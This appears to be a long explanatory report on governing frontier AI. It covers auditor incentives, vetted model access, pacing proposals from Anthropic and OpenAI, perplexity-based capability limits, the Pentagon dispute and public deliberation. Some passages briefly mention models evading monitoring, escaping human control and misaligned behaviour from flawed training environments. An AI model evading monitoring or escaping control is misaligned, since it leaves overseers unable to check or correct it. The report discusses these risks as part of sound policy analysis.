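Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

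The result for emissions is less secure than the result for honesty because it depends partly on very high readings at several factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The researchers give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those factories' records of earlier violations.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of the individual rules, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it started at the same time for every factory under the new rules. The rules may also have depended on one another, because a factory can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors work if factories choose them.

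### Would the same rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, though they think auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market of this kind. The Gujarat auditors could have measured pollution accurately, but many chose not to. AI evaluators often face the additional problem that nobody knows how to measure what they are asked to check.

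Some claims about AI can be verified by repeating the original check, just as a second engineer with the same equipment can expose a false reading from a chimney. A second evaluator could repeat a benchmark, recalculate the share of agent traffic that a company monitors, or confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. But two honest experts could disagree about whether the risk from misaligned behaviour is "very low", and Ajeya Cotra has argued that many such claims are too vague to verify at all. An accuracy bonus would not work for these claims, because nobody could establish which answer was accurate.

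Random checks work best on auditors who do many audits. If each false report has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who files ten has an 89 percent chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor who does two audits a year and falsifies both has only a 36 percent chance. With so few frontier developers, an oversight body would do better to recheck part of every audit.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but perhaps only one or two groups can properly assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons. A company would also have to show its most valuable secrets to auditors it did not choose. A regulator could reduce this problem by drawing from a list of auditors whose security it had already checked. It could also make each assignment last several years, which Duflo and colleagues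 suggest for industries where auditors need time to get to know the client.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of twelve companies would cost $12 million, less than Anthropic's average revenue over two and a half hours in the first nine months of 2026. Central payment would remove the worry about fees, though evaluators could still depend on the companies for access and future jobs.

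Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the factories at least once. A bad audit of an AI developer would currently have much milder consequences, at least in America, where the state laws impose small fines and set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. If the Indian factories are any guide, honest reports will change the behaviour of AI developers only when bad results lead to heavy penalties. The reform also did not make more factories submit to an audit. Around three in ten filed no report in a given year under either set of rules, and the same could happen in any system that companies can avoid.

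### Immature standards, few auditors and false confidence

One objection is that auditing has come too early. Evaluators do not agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and often don't write down what would make a model pass or fail. Without agreed criteria, an auditor can end up certifying whatever the company does. Brundage and colleagues answer that standards should keep their goals fixed but change their methods as the technology changes, and that companies can already publish precise claims for auditors to check. This is a good reason to start with compliance, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its release procedure. It is a weaker answer to the question of whether the procedure is strict enough.

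There are also few people to do the work, with only a few hundred worldwide testing frontier AI for safety full-time. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues think the field could still cover most developers at the lower levels by bringing in accountancy firms, security testers and academics with extra training. They may be right about the numbers, but a field that grew this fast would include many beginners, and AI companies can pay the best evaluators far more.

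The most serious danger is that a certificate will make people less careful. People tend to think a clean financial audit means there was no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The aircraft industry had a respected certification system when two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then, the American regulator was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of the plane's parts, and 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt undue pressure from managers.

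Assurance levels are partly a response to this problem, since they require auditors to state what they did not check. Expiry conditions also help, because AI companies often change their products. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. That body has had limited success, as its inspectors still complain about auditors who follow procedures but risk missing serious problems.

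Level 1 audits are the most likely to mislead. They are the cheapest and the only ones that evaluators have already carried out, and the auditor relies largely on what the company says. A company could advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and few customers would ask which level. A weak audit is better than none for an expert who reads the limitations, but a customer who sees only the word "audited" might be better off without it.

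### Would the public believe the auditor?

People who rely on an audit have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and most of them cannot check either one. Most Americans want independent safety standards but disagree about who should oversee the companies. None of the polls measured whether an audit would change anyone's mind about a developer.

People rely on auditors they have never heard of. Hardly anyone reads the safety report on a kettle, but shops and insurers may refuse to deal with a manufacturer that has none. AI audits would probably work in the same indirect way, with insurers, large customers and government buyers reading the reports and acting on them. The public might then gain some confidence from seeing a company lose a contract after a bad audit. But such confidence is fragile. After the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk in China, distrust spread to other companies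 and lasted for years.

Auditors can earn a reputation by publishing findings their clients dislike, as METR did in October. But METR's criticism of OpenAI will not reassure sceptics who think it is too close to Anthropic. These sceptics need facts they can check without judging anyone's character, above all who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could change the report. Companies could publish these details for every review, as Nguyen recommends, without waiting for better tests or new laws.

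## Who should decide how fast AI advances and who gets access?

Knowing who paid an auditor helps people judge the auditor's report, but a report that finds problems changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Several arrangements would give someone the authority to withhold a model, delay it or stop its development.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers action | What someone must verify | Whom the public must trust |
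|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The developer | A model with dangerous skills | Users' identity and purpose | The developer |
| Dario Amodei's November plan | A government agency, with licensed testers | Capabilities that outrun safeguards | Test results and how the company uses models internally | The agency and the evaluators |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers, by agreement | A model reaching an agreed score | Every developer's scores and safeguards | The developers, and a checker OpenAI hasn't named |
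| A ban on superintelligence | Congress | Work on AI that surpasses human abilities | That nobody is building it | Enforcers at home and abroad |
| Licensing on the drug model | A regulator | Every application | Evidence that a model is safe enough | The regulator's experts |
| Citizens' assembly | Politicians, on the advice of randomly chosen citizens | A question from the government | Fair selection and briefing | The organisers and the politicians |

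### Choosing who gets the strongest models

Developers already use vetted access, giving a stronger or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. In early April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for wide release and gave it only to a limited number of organisations, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

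OpenAI had started a scheme open to more people two months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that users could get fuller access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and that security teams wanting more capable or permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Because identity is much easier to check than intentions, OpenAI also kept its usage rules in force for approved users.

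Glasswing left out almost everyone, including most small software firms and independent researchers. Two of the companies it included, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. They were sensible choices anyway, because so much of the world depends on their software, but outsiders can't tell how much the business relationship influenced the decision to include them.

OpenAI's announcement describes how to apply for access but not how to appeal a refusal. American lenders have to give rejected applicants their reasons. AI developers could do the same, and let someone outside the original team review the decision. Giving reasons might help a few attackers, though the company would at least know who had applied.

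Vetted access doesn't keep a capability rare for long. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI launched its vetted-access scheme expecting many models with similar skills to be available soon, some of them free to download. Defenders therefore get a head start of some months, which helps only if they make repairs in that time.

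Governments can overrule these choices. ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) reports that US officials cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, and that both companies complied until the government reversed the orders. Emergency orders like these give the public no standard for judging whether officials chose well.

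### The July letter

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast developers build or release more capable models. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It soon had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

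The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, as Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though some news reports described the letter as a call to slow down. This limited request let people who disagree about the danger sign the same text. It also made signing easier, since no company had to give anything up.

Sam Altman didn't sign, but he said that week that the industry might have to slow down. He wanted to do it in a way that wouldn't feel like regulatory capture or collusion between the companies. Collusion would also be a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit production. By November, lawyers were advising developers on how to reduce that risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, 2026). If Congress imposed the limit, companies would largely avoid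 the problem.

### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause and named five elements for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
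- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The wait is the most original part. It targets recursive self-improvement, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about 15 months. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle to four months. Even if building took no time, the developer could complete only about four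 cycles a year, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule would therefore have little effect at first and slow development most when AI was improving itself fastest.

The same arithmetic supports a criticism from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said the plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. A cycle that shrinks from 15 months to three is five times as fast, and the wait does not limit the size of each step. That limit would have to come from the fifth element, the power to block, which depends on measurements that nobody has agreed on.

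Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of the wait, exempting safety and security work. It also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress by then, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety. Investors also already knew about the delay, since the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share filing. That filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Evaluators inside the company could check the dates quite easily and review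 a sample of projects to see whether the exemption for safety work was being abused.

Government evaluators would find it hard to tell the public what they had seen, because the evidence about AI self-improvement is also the evidence competitors most want. METR faced this problem when it examined, from 12 August to 29 October, how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unprecedented access to internal data, then redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

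Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to game them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" that was promised, mainly to protect trade secrets.

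Another objection concerns Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the essay, but said the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In the essay, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite, a federal law that states can strengthen and that leaves companies liable for the harm they cause. Bullock suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. That would test Anthropic's sincerity better than another essay, because the company could lose something by supporting a strong bill.

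### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

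Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal gives governments no specific role. OpenAI says that its September pause in training put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If companies agreed to limits without inspections, OpenAI still would not know whether its rivals were following them.

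OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what a model can do comes from learning to predict text, so developers should track how well it predicts.

Before each word in a passage, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the three words that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for the right word. Perplexity is one divided by this number, or 4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model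 and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, the company saw transformative abilities appear in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. These small drops in loss had large consequences, and nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, so anyone who set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing at what it prevented.

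Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Models predict tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. If another developer's model split the same passage into six tokens instead of three but gave it the same total probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the passage no better. Companies also test on different texts. Scoring every model on the same text, using the text's length instead of its token count, would solve part of this, but each company would have to keep the text out of its training data.

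Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. His main reason was that loss records only pretraining and misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability:

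| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a company could easily avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. He thought a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

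The capability scores are Anthropic's own, but Pachocki had already conceded the central point. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he admitted, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. He also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan's objections therefore apply most strongly to a limit based on perplexity alone, which is not quite what OpenAI proposed.

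A limit on perplexity would still be of some use. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capability rose 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for frontier developers, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this result would transfer exactly, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

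Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear but harder to reduce to one number that rival companies would accept.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the threshold in the three state laws, and that many used far fewer. If he counts computing power as the laws do, the duty in those laws to publish a report with each new frontier model would not cover most of these models. Perplexity has at least one advantage over a count of operations, because it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even though the count does not rise.

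### Capture, concentrated power and the case for a full stop

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he had earlier dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The charge of regulatory capture is more serious against Amodei's plan than it was against SB 53, because a small firm can write the documents a transparency law requires, but mandatory tests, resident evaluators and a wait before each new generation would cost far more. Congress could exempt small firms, as the states did, though some exempt firms could still train dangerous models.

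Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related argument that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. If those officials were corrupt, partisan or wrong, their bad decisions would apply to every developer.

Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify, fear concentration of power most. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has opposed Amodei on open-source AI all year, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Open models let people work without permission from a company or a government, and outsiders can study them. Giving access only to vetted users widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, as would a law that delayed releases but let companies use their best models internally. A limit on development could narrow the gap by making the leaders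 wait while others caught up. This is one reason to apply limits to internal use, as Amodei proposes, though he also wants to make leading models harder to copy.

None of these rules resolves the conflict with open models. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator who wanted to prevent misuse would have to decide whether to allow an open model before its release, with less evidence.

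Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't approve models one at a time, because scientists don't know how to determine what a model might do later, and that approval could therefore make a dangerous company look safe.

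If they are right about the science, a pause has the practical advantage that an inspector can more easily tell whether a large data centre is training a model than whether the model is safe. But the permanent ban would bring back the measurement problem, since somebody must decide when AI has surpassed human abilities. And as companies learn to train strong models with less computing power, inspectors would have to watch a larger number of smaller sites.

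The main argument against the United States pausing alone is that China could catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, one wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. An open-ended pause would use up all of it. The actual loss from a 90-day wait would be smaller because other work would continue, and Amodei hopes tighter export controls on chips would preserve the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is bigger than Amodei suggests. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined, since Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

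### When the government distrusts the developer

Most of these proposals assume that the government would restrain companies, but Anthropic wanted to restrain the government when it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

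A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, by contrast, a federal court in California had concluded that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

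The Pentagon's worry about control is reasonable, whatever its motives. A commander who relies on Claude, like the researchers who used Fable 5 in June, cannot tell whether the company has changed how the model answers. Anthropic could supply a fixed copy that it was unable to alter remotely. But then it could not correct a dangerous fault in that copy or withdraw it from a customer who misused it, and most safeguards depend on that kind of control.

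The case also matters for proposals to give the government power over AI training. The government buys AI for its armed forces, and a company that needed its approval to train the next model would find it harder to refuse a military contract. An agency with its own budget, published criteria and decisions that companies can challenge in court would be safer than one that answers to the defence department. Some risk would remain, since two courts have already disagreed about how officials treated one developer.

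### Could an agency license AI like a drug?

Under Amodei's plan, a developer could go ahead unless an agency blocked it. In the United States, by contrast, a drug manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until it has tested the medicine in the laboratory and then on people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the results. The company has to produce the evidence, so an unanswered question counts against approval.

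The rule helped keep thalidomide off the American market. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked the company that wanted to sell it there for better evidence. She could block the drug without proving that it was dangerous. It was already on sale in Europe, where it caused thousands of birth defects.

Licensing can also damage trust in the regulator. In 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after most of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence did not show it worked. Three of them resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. The public could find out about the disagreement because the advisers had voted in public. An AI agency could also have its advisers vote in public, even if it kept the technical evidence secret.

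Other parts of the drug approval model fit AI badly. Researchers can count deaths or recoveries in a drug trial, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI model would escape human control. A medicine also stays the same after approval, while AI developers keep changing their models and safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests, so approval before sale would have come too late to prevent it. An AI licence would therefore have to cover training and internal use.

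Another difficulty is that government review can be slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The FDA normally aims to review a new drug in about ten months, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. An agency could review only large jumps in capability, but then it would need a reliable way to recognise them. Review would also delay any medical or scientific benefits of a new model, and regulators tend to hear less about such losses than about the victims of a product they approved.

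### Asking the public

Technical tests cannot settle some of these decisions, such as how much risk people should accept in return for faster medical research. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, but he did not propose a way to decide.

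Elections are the usual way for the public to influence policy, but voters choose between parties on many issues at once. A poll can focus on AI alone, but most people who answer have had little time or reason to study it. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people at random to reflect the population. The members hear from experts on several sides, discuss the question and vote on recommendations.

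Ireland offers the best-known example. Starting in 2016, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairperson considered several subjects, including the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Most members wanted to end the ban, and about two-thirds of voters agreed with them in a 2018 referendum. The result suggests that a small group can reach a conclusion the wider public will accept on a divisive question, though it doesn't prove that the assembly changed anyone's mind. Voters had the final say, so nobody had to trust the assembly completely.

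France shows how the process can fail. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens for climate policies and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of them. The citizens met again in 2021 and graded the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's rules did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias. Ordinary people can therefore contribute usable rules. But Anthropic chose the question, which did not cover how soon it should train its next model, and remained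 free to ignore the answer. The participants also voted online without discussing the subject together.

An assembly on pacing would be harder to run. Its members could decide whether a three-month wait was worthwhile, but they would need experts to tell them whether it would work, and many of those experts have worked for the developers or hope for funding from them. The organisers would have to publish who briefed the members and who paid those experts. An American assembly would also leave out most of the people who would bear the risk, so other countries might hold their own. To avoid repeating the French disappointment, a legislature could commit in advance to vote on each recommendation by a fixed date.
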